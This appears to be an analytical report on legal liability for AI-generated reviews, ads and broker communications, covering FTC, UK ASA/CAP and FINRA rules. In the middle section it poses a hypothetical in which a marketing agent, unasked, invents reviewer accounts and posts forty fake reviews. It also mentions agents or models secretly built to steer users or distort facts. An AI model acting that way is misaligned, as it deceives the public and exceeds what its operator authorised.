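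Ferguson thought Rytr resembled none of these. It had not written a false pitch for others to pass on, and its tool, unlike a lottery punch board, had an honest use, because a real customer could use it to draft a real review. He accepted that the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses can be liable, but only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the buyer will use it to break the law. His example was a 1963 case in which the Waltham Watch Company had licensed its famous name to a clock seller, who used it to make people think Waltham had made the clocks. Waltham knew, did nothing and was liable. Ferguson argued that if the FTC did not have to prove knowledge, it could prosecute the makers of pencils, paper and word processors.

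*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) mainly addressed the unfairness claim. Holyoak asked why Rytr offered up to three versions of a draft if, as the FTC assumed, subscribers posted the drafts unchanged. She also saw benefits that the FTC had left out. For example, a draft that mentioned shedding might remind a dog owner that the dog had in fact been shedding more, and the owner could then write a more useful review.

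The strongest point in both dissents is the lack of evidence that Rytr's drafts were published. The FTC does not have to find a consumer who was fooled, but an unpublished draft cannot mislead anyone. Investigators with Rytr's records could probably have searched review sites for matching text.

Ferguson's comparison with pencils is weaker. A pencil maker keeps no record of what its customers write, whereas the FTC found the handbag reviews in Rytr's own files. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one person to need 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, so under Ferguson's own test Rytr arguably had reason to know what that account was for. This argument applies only to the heaviest users, so it would have supported an order to limit volume or check suspicious accounts much better than a ban on the whole feature. Holyoak objected to the ban as too broad for a similar reason.

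### The reversal

By December 2025 Ferguson was chair of the FTC. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and reconsider any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set aside the Rytr order with Rytr's consent, the agency's first step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners adopted most of the dissents' reasoning. They named three situations in which a supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

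- It supplies deceptive marketing material that a seller then uses.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners concluded that the complaint described none of them. The FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that subscribers were publishing the reviews. The commissioners' reasoning on unfairness is weaker. They treated the tool's ability to produce convincing reviews quickly and easily as evidence of a legitimate use, but that ability is at least as useful to a forger as to an honest customer.

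No court has examined the FTC's reasoning in either decision. Rytr settled in 2024 and agreed to the reversal in 2025, so both decisions reflect the views of the majority of commissioners at the time, and a later majority could change course again. Even so, the FTC kept the principle that a supplier can be liable. If a tool has both honest and dishonest uses, liability depends on what the supplier knew or had reason to know. The FTC would have a much stronger case if it could show that customers had published the false reviews.

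### The rule on fake reviews

The reversal did not affect a rule the FTC had issued about five weeks before it charged Rytr. The rule bans businesses from buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*.

The rule prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, has used the product or had the experience described. It also prohibits a business from buying such a review of its own products, or spreading a false testimonial about them, if it "knew or should have known" that the content was false.

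That condition applies to buying reviews and spreading testimonials. The ban on writing and creating them does not include it, presumably because a person who invents a customer knows that the customer is invented. This assumption may not hold for an AI agent, since a business could "create" a false review through its agent without knowing that the review exists. When the FTC asks a court for civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, it must still show that the business actually knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly imply it did.

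This rule would mostly not have covered Rytr's tool. The FTC defined a consumer review as one that appears on a site for displaying reviews, and a draft that no one has posted doesn't qualify. The rule would have covered the people who posted the drafts or paid for them.

### A different charge: suppressing accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC again addressed the suppliers of AI, with a new argument, in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A policy statement sets out how an agency intends to enforce existing law and creates no new duties. According to the FTC's announcement (FTC, 2026), President Trump ordered this one in December 2025 to address state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments on it.

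The argument has four steps.

1. AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow. The evidence is marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including xAI's description of its chatbot as a "truth-seeking AI companion" (PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026)).
2. Consumers believe the promise. They ask AI systems about their health, money and relationships, and the FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept the answers without checking more than 90% of the time, according to the law firm Steptoe.
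3. A company then deliberately designs its system to pursue some other aim and does not tell users. The FTC's example is a model secretly trained to bend factual answers to correct what its developer regards as "historical injustices".
4. The gap between the promise and the design is likely to mislead people who rely on the answers. The company's motive makes no difference. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) lists profit among the possible motives, alongside a wish to shape public opinion and compliance with state law.

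Under the theory, a hallucination (a false answer caused by the technology's limits) is not a violation. However, a company may break the law by misstating how often its system hallucinates (Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026)). A company can also avoid liability by telling users what else its system is designed to do, but the notice must be prominent and persistent, so a sentence in the terms of service is not enough.

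The FTC's main example of state pressure is Colorado's revised AI law, which takes effect in January 2027 and can hold AI companies responsible for discriminatory results when customers use their products. The FTC fears that companies will adjust outputs without telling users to reduce the risk of being held responsible. It argues that federal law overrides any state law that would force a company to deceive its users.

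### The objections

The lawyer Bilal Sayyed's comment is the most useful because he accepts much of the FTC's approach. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that motive is irrelevant, that hidden disclaimers don't work and that hallucinations should be left out. He mostly disputes the first two steps. Under the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, the agency must show that a company made a claim. If the claim is only implied, and not clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence such as surveys. In the proposal, the FTC instead infers one industry-wide promise from several companies' slogans. One of them, "Meet your thinking partner", looks to him like the kind of sales talk that the FTC normally excuses.

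In Sayyed's view, the 90% figure doesn't fill the gap. It may show that people rely on AI answers, but they could do so while expecting the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes in the draft that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once and that consumers often expect this, but it does not explain which undisclosed aims would surprise consumers enough to count as deception.

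He also finds the proposal lopsided. An undisclosed safety refusal also denies users what they asked for, yet the FTC exempts refusals to produce certain content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Its examples of wrongful steering nearly all concern equity, discrimination or left-wing ideology. If a regulator punishes hidden aims of one political kind and excuses others, a court may suspect that it is policing opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) also raised the First Amendment and asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, argued that the agency has generally avoided First Amendment problems by limiting itself to commercial speech. A chatbot's answer to a history question usually isn't commercial speech, though an advertisement for the chatbot clearly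 is.

Civil rights and consumer groups criticize the proposal's idea of accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate, citing more than a decade of research on AI systems. For instance, a hiring model that underrates qualified women becomes more accurate when its developer corrects this. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), joined by eight other organizations, also asked for the proposal to be withdrawn. The libertarian Cato Institute shares the FTC's worry about state laws that dictate what AI systems produce but prefers to address inaccuracy through education.

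The FTC's argument about Colorado is probably its weakest. Sayyed points out that a company can obey the state law and then tell users it has done so. The FTC itself reasons that an adequate notice removes the deception, so the company can comply with both sets of rules.

The FTC did not appear to have adopted the statement by early December 2026. The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as proposed at the end of August.

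### Whose words are at issue

The two cases are compatible because the complaint against Rytr concerned what subscribers might do with a tool, while the 2026 proposal concerns what a developer tells people about its own product. Holyoak had argued in 2024 that a company is directly liable for deception only if it made the misleading representation itself, and the proposal is consistent with that limit. Ferguson also backed the FTC's case against DoNotPay, which marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", on the day he dissented over Rytr. His question at the Reuters event in September 2026, about what anyone would do with a tool, follows the same reasoning.

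The FTC has been less consistent about evidence. It faulted the Rytr complaint for speculating about harm without identifying a single published review. Yet in its policy statement, the FTC claims that companies secretly train models to distort facts, and according to Sayyed, it supports this with only one news report about an employee's remarks. A policy statement doesn't have to prove a violation as a complaint does, but the FTC would need much better evidence to bring a case under the statement.

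### Who answers when an agent invents the reviews

Rytr's subscribers could read the drafts before copying them, but an agent can post reviews that nobody has checked. Suppose a roofing company hires a freelance marketer to improve its online rating. The marketer uses a marketing agent that a small software firm built on a large developer's general-purpose model. In AI supply-chain terms, the roofer is the deployer, the marketer is the operator and the software firm is the agent builder. The marketer tells the agent to raise the roofer's rating on review sites. The agent could email past customers and ask for reviews. Instead, without being told to, it opens accounts under invented names and posts forty glowing reviews.

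| Theory | Developer | Agent builder | Operator (marketer) | Deployer (roofer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception through the reviews | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Likely if it ran the agent itself; harder through a marketer |
| Fake reviews rule | Unlikely | Untested | Likely | If it bought reviews that it knew or should have known were false |
| Means and instrumentalities | Only with knowledge or reason to know | Only with knowledge or reason to know | Not needed | Not needed |
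| July 2026 proposal | Only for hidden steering of its users | Only for hidden steering of its users | No | No |

The marketer is the easiest party to hold liable, because the agent is the marketer's instrument and deception does not require intent. The ban on creating false reviews also applies to businesses like the marketer's, although the FTC might not win penalties if the marketer did not know about the reviews.

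The roofer's liability is less clear. Ferguson wrote in the Rytr dissent, citing an appeals court decision, that a company is liable for deception by outside marketing affiliates only if it actually knows about the deception and either takes part or lets it continue despite having the authority to stop it. Under that test, a roofer who never looked might not be liable. If forty strangers praised the company in one week, the FTC could argue under the fake reviews rule that the roofer "should have known", but it would first have to persuade a court that paying a marketer amounts to buying reviews.

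The case against the agent builder depends largely on how far its product differs from Rytr's. Holyoak stressed that Rytr's users chose the tone and decided whether to revise a draft and whether to post it. Here the agent made all those decisions. If the builder runs the agent on its own servers, its logs may also contain the evidence of publication that the FTC lacked in 2024. Because the builder's agent wrote and published the false text, a court might even ask whether the builder "created" the reviews within the meaning of the rule.

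The knowledge requirement is still the difficulty. Usually the supplier knows that its customer is dishonest, but this marketer meant no harm. The marketer's lack of intent should not protect a builder who knows about the fault, since the builder is supplying the means for conduct that breaks the law whether or not it was deliberate. But the builder may know nothing until a review site blocks the accounts and complains. The rule therefore gives some advantage to a builder who never tests its agent, because tests that turn up fake reviews would give it knowledge before the first sale. The words "reason to know" reduce that advantage only if courts expect builders to look for such faults.

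The developer is further removed from the conduct. Thousands of businesses use its model for ordinary purposes, and the developer may be unable to tell this agent's traffic from other marketing work. It would probably face means-and-instrumentalities liability only if someone had reported the problem and it had done nothing.

The July proposal would not help much either. The FTC wants to protect people who use an AI system from hidden aims built into it. The victims here are homeowners reading reviews, who never used the system and received no promise from the developer. Even an agent built to lie to the public for its customers could be pursuing the aim those customers set. The proposal would better fit a case such as an agent secretly designed to spend the marketer's budget with the builder's business partners. Arnold & Porter warns that businesses that fine-tune or deploy someone else's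 model could face enforcement too, even though they have little control over the underlying model.

A builder's greatest legal risk comes from its own advertising. If it tells customers that its agent gathers only genuine reviews, it needs evidence for that claim. A builder that made the claim without ever testing whether the agent invents reviews would be breaking the law even before an invented review appeared.

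## When AI makes the advertisements: the UK and international advertising codes

In the Rytr case, the FTC tried to curb dishonest businesses by acting against their software supplier. Advertising codes place responsibility first on the business selling the product, whoever wrote the advertisement.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces the UK's CAP Code, written by an industry body called the Committee of Advertising Practice. The ASA cannot fine anyone, so it relies on publicity for its rulings, on platforms that agree to remove advertisements, and on regulators with legal powers who can take over serious cases.

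### Who answers for an advertisement

Under the ICC Code, marketers are responsible for their advertising even when they outsource the work. Agencies, platforms, influencers and developers of AI tools also have duties, in proportion to their role, their expected professional knowledge and the control they have. In its March 2026 guide, the ICC applies this to AI and adds that companies supplying AI advertising tools should disclose enough for marketers to know when a campaign contains AI output, and that contracts should commit every party to the relevant codes.

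The division of responsibility is less clear when a platform's software both writes and places the advertisement. The ICC Code makes social media companies responsible for the results of their algorithms, and marketers responsible for the results of any algorithm or AI they use. Both rules seem to apply to an advertisement that a social network generates for a shop.

The ASA has mostly held advertisers responsible for advertisements made with AI. Its 2026 guidance, *AI and Deepfakes*, tells them to "sense-check" whatever an AI tool produces, including for stereotypes the tool may have picked up. It cites a ruling against the clothing company Stripe & Stare over an advertisement on a gaming website that showed a model with her top unbuttoned. Google's automated tools had produced the advertisement, but the ASA held that the company was still primarily responsible.

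### Four companies and one advertisement

The ASA's *Polyverse Inc* ruling shows that many companies can handle an advertisement without any of them choosing where it appears. In September 2023 a player of the mobile game Pocket Champs saw an advertisement for AI Mirror, a photo-editing app. It showed a woman with a cartoon-style face bending forward in very small shorts, with the words "Try this Ai effect". The player complained that it objectified women and that the advertiser had targeted it irresponsibly.

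Polyverse, the company behind the app, said an agency had uploaded the advertisement and the advertising network's algorithm had placed it in the game. The game's publisher, Madbox, said it showed so many advertisements through automated networks that people could intervene only after an advertisement had appeared, and then only to a limited extent. AppLovin, the network, said its terms required advertisers to obey the law and its content policies. By these accounts, nobody had decided to show this advertisement to the game's players. Lewis Silkin's *In-game ad found to objectify women* (2023), a law firm's note, criticized the apparent lack of accountability among the companies.

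The ASA upheld both complaints and directed its instructions to Polyverse. It did not have to examine the algorithm, because it found the advertisement unsuitable for any game. An advertisement that suits one audience and not another would be harder to rule on, because the fault would lie in the placement, and perhaps only the network would know why its software had picked that audience.

AppLovin made the most useful change. It paused the advertisements and required Polyverse to get approval before uploading new ones, which restored a check before publication. In a later study of mobile game advertisements, *Online ad supply pathway of in-app ads that harmfully objectify women*, the ASA still held the advertiser responsible but said other companies had a vital part in spotting and blocking such advertisements.

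### When the advertiser blames the software

In Polyverse's case the algorithm only placed the advertisement, but Phlo, an online clinic, said software had written its text. Phlo's Google advertisement offered "Weight loss Injections", and the CAP Code forbids advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. According to the ASA's *Phlo Technologies Ltd* ruling, Phlo said Google's Dynamic Search Ads had generated the text automatically from the user's search. Google replied that the product builds its headlines from the advertiser's website, and that advertisers choose whether to use it.

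These accounts differ on whether the phrase came from the customer's search or the clinic's website, but the ASA didn't need to settle that. It considered how consumers would understand the words, consulted the medicines regulator and upheld the case without discussing the automation in its reasoning.

Golden Vape, a vape seller, listed its products on eBay, whose terms let outside partners advertise sellers' listings. Sellers could not opt out, and eBay did not notify them when a partner advertised their goods. One partner created a Google advertisement for a vape product, and the CAP Code bans such advertisements in paid online space. In *Golden Vape UK Ltd* (2025), the ASA accepted that the seller had no input into the advertisement and did not know about it, but found that, as the marketer, it was still responsible for making sure its advertisements complied.

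If a seller is responsible for an advertisement by a company it had never dealt with, it will also be responsible for one by an AI agent that it set running. The rule is hard on Golden Vape, which could have prevented the breach only by leaving eBay, and it fits poorly with the ICC's idea that responsibility should depend on control. The result is more tolerable because Golden Vape paid no fine and only had to make sure such advertisements did not appear again. A regulator that could impose large fines would have more reason to ask what the seller could have done to prevent the breach.

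### How an automated campaign chooses its words

Advertisers used to approve a finished advertisement before paying to show it. With an automated campaign system, the advertiser sets a budget and a goal, such as sales, and provides a website and perhaps some pictures and phrases. The system writes headlines, combines them with descriptions and images, and shows different versions to different people. It then counts clicks or purchases and spends more of the budget on the versions that do best. Some systems keep writing new versions while the campaign runs.

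Suppose a system has fifteen headlines and four descriptions, and each advertisement shows three headlines and two descriptions in some order. The headlines can be arranged in 15 × 14 × 13 ways and the descriptions in 4 × 3 ways, so nineteen short phrases can produce 32,760 advertisements. A person could approve the phrases in a few minutes, but could not approve every combination in that time.

Live testing also affects which version most people see. Suppose the system writes ten versions of an advertisement, one of which makes a false health claim. It shows each version to 2,000 different people, and 2% click on each honest version while 3% click on the false one. The false version will very probably get the most clicks. If it does, and the system shows only that version to the next 80,000 people, 82,000 of the campaign's 100,000 viewers will have seen the false claim.

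Nobody in this example meant to deceive. The software has no measure of whether an ad is true unless someone adds one. Mondaq's *UK ASA rules unqualified sustainable fashion Google ads misleading*, a legal commentary, warns that AI tools may push brands towards less compliant wording because such wording performs better, and that this will not be a defence.

### Evidence that must exist first

The CAP Code also has a substantiation rule, which the clothing brand Superdry broke with a Google advertisement that read "Sustainable Style. Unlock a wardrobe that combines style and sustainability".

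According to the ASA's ruling in *Supergroup Internet Ltd* (2025), Superdry supplied certificates for individual products and order data showing that 64% of the garments, footwear and accessories it bought contained sustainably sourced material. It explained that the advertisement was part of Performance Max, Google's automated campaign product, so the page a shopper reached depended on what they had searched for. The evidence for each product was on that product's page.

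The ASA judged the advertisement by what readers would take from it. Because the advertisement did not qualify its claim, they were likely to think that nothing Superdry sold harmed the environment at any stage of its life cycle. Superdry had no evidence for that. The company admitted that it had produced the advertisement in error but denied misleading anyone.

The ruling does not establish whether a person or Google's software wrote the slogan. Either could have made the mistake of compressing many qualified facts into one unqualified claim. A language model is especially likely to make it because advertisers use the model to summarize a website in a few persuasive words.

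The ICC also asks in its checklists how marketers will preserve the evidence for AI-generated claims. If an agent invents a claim during a campaign, there may be no evidence for it.

An advertiser could give the agent a closed list of claims for which it already holds evidence, and block all others. This would stop the agent from inventing a claim that a herbal supplement "cures" insomnia. It would work less well against misleading claims that arise from combining elements of an ad. For example, "clinically tested" may be true of one cream in a range but false of the cream pictured beside the words.

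A statement that is acceptable in one place can also breach the code in another. The rule in Golden Vape's case allows factual claims about vape products on a seller's own website but bans promoting the products in paid online advertisements. Software that builds advertisements from an advertiser's website could therefore copy a permitted sentence into an advertisement where the code forbids it. An advertiser would need to list which claims the agent may make and where it may use each one.

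### One ruling, thousands of versions

In each of these rulings, the ASA ordered that the advertisement not appear again in the form it had investigated. This order has little effect on a system that was going to replace the wording anyway. Superdry's software could comply by changing "Sustainable Style" to "Style that's kinder to the planet", a claim with much the same fault.

The ASA therefore also gives a general instruction. It told Superdry to make the basis of future environmental claims clear and to hold strong evidence for absolute ones, which also covers the new slogan. But someone has to notice the new slogan, and a complaint about any one version is less likely if each reaches only a few hundred people.

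### Is a chat an advertisement?

The CAP Code applies only to the kinds of communication it specifies. CAP's *Scope of the Code* (2010), the introduction to the current edition, lists emails, text messages, paid online advertisements and marketing on a company's own website. It excludes private correspondence and live oral communications, such as telephone calls. Under these provisions, the code would cover an AI agent's marketing emails but not its live sales calls.

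| What the agent does | Does the CAP Code apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a search or social media advertisement | Yes | The advertiser pays for the space |
| Sends sales emails that nobody requested | Yes | The code lists emails |
| Writes a sponsored message inside an AI chat service | Very probably | The advertiser pays for the space |
| Answers a shopper's question on the seller's website | Unclear | The code covers the website but probably not a bespoke reply |
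| Telephones a customer and holds a conversation | Probably not | The code excludes live calls |

The fourth row matters most for sales agents. CAP's *Remit* (2024), an advice note that does not bind the ASA, explains that "bespoke correspondence" with one consumer about their specific query is likely to be outside the code. A standard message sent to many people to encourage them to buy something is likely to be inside it, even if it arrives with a bill.

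This distinction worked when a personal reply took a person's time. An agent's replies are bespoke in their wording, but they come from the same instructions and model. A hundred customers who ask about poor sleep might receive the same false claim about a supplement in different words. The ASA could reasonably treat a recurring claim as a standard message, even though the wording varies. The code's rule for doubtful cases doesn't help, because it makes the ASA more likely to act when the material is in paid space, and a shop does not pay for space on its own website.

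A chat's status under the code can also change partway through. The code excludes messages about a past purchase unless they solicit new business, so an agent that explains a late delivery and then recommends a warranty has probably moved from excluded correspondence to something closer to advertising.

Under CAP's *Remit* guidance, the code covers some recorded telephone messages but not live calls. An AI voice agent that composes its answers during the call does not clearly fit either category, because it is not a recording and no person is speaking live. The exclusion for live calls would probably apply, because the customer experiences an ordinary conversation.

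The paid cases are easier, and they now include conversations with chatbots. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the UK on 11 August 2026. *Advertising in ChatGPT* (Farnham, Mason and Deamer, 2026), a note for retailers, describes how an advertiser could reach someone who is discussing how to train for their first 10K race. The code should cover the sponsored message in that conversation, but not ChatGPT's ordinary advice on running shoes, unless a seller has paid for it or controls it.

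A chat outside the CAP Code is still subject to consumer law, so the CMA could act against a shop whose agent misled customers. But the customer could not use the ASA's free complaints service. CAP could bring such chats within the code by amending its scope. It made a comparable change on 1 September 2025, when the code began to cover unpaid online marketing aimed at UK consumers by overseas companies whose UK licences require them to follow it, such as gambling operators (CAP, 2025).

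### What the monitoring system can see

The ASA no longer relies only on complaints. It found both the Phlo and the Superdry advertisements with its Active Ad Monitoring system. In a briefing note, the ASA describes three stages. Software collects advertisements from social media, search results and display space. Machine-learning models, increasingly including large language models, then pick out those that may break a rule. Staff review the flagged advertisements and decide what to do.

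The system scanned 3 million advertisements in 2023 and 28 million in 2024, according to the ASA's *2024 key performance indicators (KPIs)*. In 2025 it scanned 59.6 million, according to the ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives*, and the regulator secured multi-year commitments from Google and Meta to improve its access to their advertisement libraries.

The results have not grown in proportion. Advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 advertisements in 2025 because of the ASA's work, 34% fewer than in 2024. All but 399 concerned prescription-only medicines, and the number outside that field fell by 84%. The ASA credits data science with identifying 68 of the 298 formal rulings it published (about 23%), but its performance figures do not show what share of the 22,383 corrections began with the monitoring system. The correction totals may mostly reflect which problems the ASA chose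 to pursue that year.

A trial on alcohol advertising gives a better measure of the system's accuracy. In the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), staff gave a language model the alcohol rules, examples from past rulings and the principles that experts apply, and had it assess nearly 6,000 paid advertisements. After experts had checked the flags, the ASA estimated that 96% of the advertisements for alcoholic drinks and venues complied. Only about 40% of the model's flags were possible breaches, and it caught only about 65% of the advertisements with problems. At those rates, staff would have to read about 163 flagged advertisements to find 65 of every 100 with problems.

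Those rates are still useful to a regulator that could never read 6,000 advertisements by hand for one sector. But the law firm Osborne Clarke points out that the trial concentrated on fairly straightforward breaches. A model can detect that an advertisement calls a beer "gentle on the waistline", but someone at the ASA has to write to a mattress seller to find out whether it has test results to support a claim.

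The system also works on advertisements one at a time. When it published the trial, the ASA said it was exploring ways to link advertisements from the same campaign. Without that link, a campaign with thousands of versions looks like thousands of unrelated advertisements, and the ASA can't tell whether a false claim was a one-off or part of the version the software had settled on.

The ASA's scans cover some unpaid posts. In the first half of 2025, 84% of the corrected advertisements were unpaid, according to the ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* (2025). But the sources the ASA lists do not include private chats, personal emails or telephone calls, and no public library holds them. Wider scanning would not help with a shop's sales agent, because only the shop, its software supplier and the customers can read the agent's conversations. The ASA could ask the shop for transcripts, but it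 would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

### Should AI-made advertisements carry a label?

The codes treat AI as one more way to make an advertisement, so an advertiser doesn't have to mention it unless leaving it out would mislead people. As of September 2025, no UK advertising rule specifically required disclosure, according to RPC's *CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads* (2025), though CAP had warned that this could change quickly. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes a duty to disclose deepfakes.

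A ruling on a toy dog is the best argument for the neutral approach. The seller, WiggyDog, promoted the toy with footage of what looked like real or AI-generated puppies, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The ASA found the advertisement misleading because the company could not show that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog. That finding did not depend on whether the puppies were real or AI-generated. Even if the video had been labelled "AI-generated", buyers might still have expected a lifelike pet, because the label would not have described the toy.

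The ICC makes the same point in general terms. Disclosure will not ordinarily cure a claim that is false for some other reason. Labelling every advertisement that involves AI would also not help anyone pick out the deceptive ones if most advertisements involve some AI, for instance to remove a background or shorten a sentence.

Labels are more useful where the use of AI is itself misleading. The ICC's example is an artificial person who appears to be a real customer or a dentist recommending a product. Viewers give weight to the recommendation because they think someone has used the product or has professional knowledge. The rules on misleading advertising already cover this, so a specific labelling duty would add more certainty than protection, because the ASA would not have to decide case by case whether viewers were fooled. However, honest advertisers would have to label harmless pictures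 too.

Supporters of AI-specific rules have a stronger case for record-keeping duties. Rules could require an advertiser or platform to keep every version of an ad that an automated campaign showed, with its dates, the number of people who saw it and the evidence for its claims. The ASA could then order a company to withdraw a claim in all its forms and check that it had done so. These duties would not change the content standard, and the ICC Code already has some provisions of this kind, such as requiring marketers who automate their communications to exercise "due oversight".

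The duty would suit platforms better than small shops. A platform already measures how each version performs to choose between them, whereas a shop may see only a summary. The ASA has been working with social media and advertising companies on permanent principles for platforms and intermediaries, which it expected to complete in 2026. RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* noted in June that the regulator had not yet set out their final requirements.

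## When messages are too many for human approval: FINRA's rule on broker communications

The ASA usually examines an advertisement after the public has seen it. FINRA's Rule 2210 is stricter and requires US brokerage firms to have a qualified person approve most promotional material before customers receive it. This works only if a firm produces no more material than its supervisors can read, and an AI agent can produce more than that in an afternoon. In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement for prior approval, partly because of AI.

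### Three classes of message

Rule 2210 sorts a firm's written messages by who receives them and how many people that is.

- A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Retail investors are, roughly, ordinary members of the public.
- Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as banks and large funds.

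The fair-and-balanced standard and the ban on exaggerated or promissory claims apply to all three classes. The classes differ in how the firm must supervise them.

A "registered principal" must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A principal is a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam, which must match the product. FINRA explains in its FAQ on the rule that a principal qualified only for mutual funds and similar products may not approve an advertisement for a business development company, which invests in smaller businesses.

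Correspondence needs no approval in advance. The firm must have written procedures for reviewing it, train its staff in them, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. Firms may supervise two kinds of retail communication the same way: posts in interactive online forums, and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services, such as general commentary on the day's markets.

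The 25-person threshold is presumably a rough measure of possible harm. A careless letter to six clients misleads at most six people, and no firm could function if a principal had to read every letter first. A mass mailing could mislead thousands, but a principal has to read it only once. Both parts of this reasoning assume that each separate letter takes separate effort.

In response to a question in May 2024, FINRA said that a chatbot's messages could belong to any of the three classes, depending on their nature and how many people received them, and that firms must supervise them accordingly. If the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, Regulation Best Interest also applies. This separate federal rule requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation.

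FINRA did not explain how to count messages that a chatbot words differently each time. The 30-day period complicates the count even for a simple chatbot. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer on 1 June that a certain bond fund suits nervous savers, then gives much the same answer to other customers. When the 26th customer receives it on 20 June, the answer has arguably become a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before 1 June. A human broker who keeps reusing an email can make the same mistake, but at least knows that it is the same email.

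### One communication or 100,000 letters?

Suppose a brokerage firm instructs an AI agent to promote a new bond fund to its 100,000 retail clients. The agent reads each client's account history and writes each client a different email. It writes to a retired teacher about steady income and to a young engineer about balancing a portfolio full of technology shares. Nobody at the firm reads the emails before they go out.

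There is a good case for treating the emails as one retail communication in 100,000 versions. One firm produced them from one set of instructions to promote one product to far more than 25 people. A firm that mailed everyone the same letter with a different first name at the top could not plausibly call it 100,000 separate letters. If small changes in wording made each email a separate communication, any firm could avoid approval by telling its software to vary the text.

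The case for counting the emails as 100,000 separate letters starts from the definition, which counts the people who receive a written communication. Each email has one recipient. Brokers have always been free to write to their clients one at a time about the same fund without a principal's approval. FINRA's guidance on filing also gives this reading some support. A firm that has filed an advertisement need not file it again after changing its colours or layout, or file each fact sheet that updates the figures in a filed template. The template exclusion mostly does not cover rewritten prose. If rewritten prose makes a new communication, each of the agent's emails is a new communication with one recipient. But this guidance concerns which documents FINRA's staff need to see, and FINRA did not write it with AI agents in mind.

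| How the firm classes the emails | What the current rule requires | Principal's time at three minutes an email |
|---|---|---|
| One identical email to everyone | Approval of one text before use | 3 minutes |
| One retail communication in 100,000 versions | Approval before use, apparently of every version | 5,000 hours |
| 100,000 separate letters | Procedures, training and later review | The firm decides; 15 hours for a sample of 300 |

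The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, at least when the emails make the same pitch, but a firm has an obvious reason to prefer the second. The answer is less clear if the agent chooses from 500 products, because it may mention some of them to only a dozen clients. A faulty claim about one of those products would reach no more people than an ordinary broker's letters.

A firm might compromise by having a principal approve the agent's instructions and a few sample emails, then treat the rest as versions of what they approved. Firms use templates in a similar way, but instructions to a language model don't fix the wording as a template does. They only make some sentences more likely than others, so the principal would be approving emails that had not yet been written.

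### What a sample can show

Reviewing 100,000 emails at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years for one principal who works 2,000 hours a year. To send the campaign within four weeks, the firm would need more than 30 principals reading full time, each reviewing 160 versions of the same pitch every day. They probably would not read the last email of the day as carefully as the first.

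A firm that treats the emails as letters would probably read a sample instead. Suppose a principal reads 300 randomly chosen emails and finds no faults. If a share *p* of all the emails is faulty, the chance of finding no faulty email in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This reverses the calculation for reviewing chatbot conversations.

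A clean sample of 300 is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 bad emails among the 100,000, or 1%. If the principal finds one bad email in the sample, the upper limit rises to about 1,600, or 1.6%.

A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to read. To bring the limit down to 100 bad emails, the principal would have to read about 3,000, which takes 150 hours. Bringing it down to ten would take about 26,000 emails and 1,300 hours.

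These figures also assume that the principal notices every fault. If the principal misses half of them, finding no faults in 300 emails shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. Some faults can't be detected by reading the email alone. For example, if an email tells a client "you hold no other bonds", the principal has to check the client's account to know whether that is true.

Random sampling works worst when faults cluster, as they did in Air Canada's rare questions about bereavement fares. Suppose the agent misstates the early withdrawal charge in half of its emails to 500 clients over the age of 80. That makes 250 bad emails, or 0.25% of the total, and a random sample of 300 has a 47% chance of missing them all. Ten emails from that group would almost certainly include a bad one. A firm that uses an agent to tailor its messages should therefore sample by type of client, with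 extra attention to the clients an error could hurt most.

The timing of the review matters as much as the sample size. The agent could draft all 100,000 emails, and the firm could read 300 and send the batch only if those are clean, much as factories accept or reject batches of parts. The same 15 hours of reading would then prevent harm, whereas reading a sample after sending only measures it. Rule 2210 does not require firms to review correspondence before sending it, and this kind of review isn't possible in a live chat.

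### The proposal to drop universal approval

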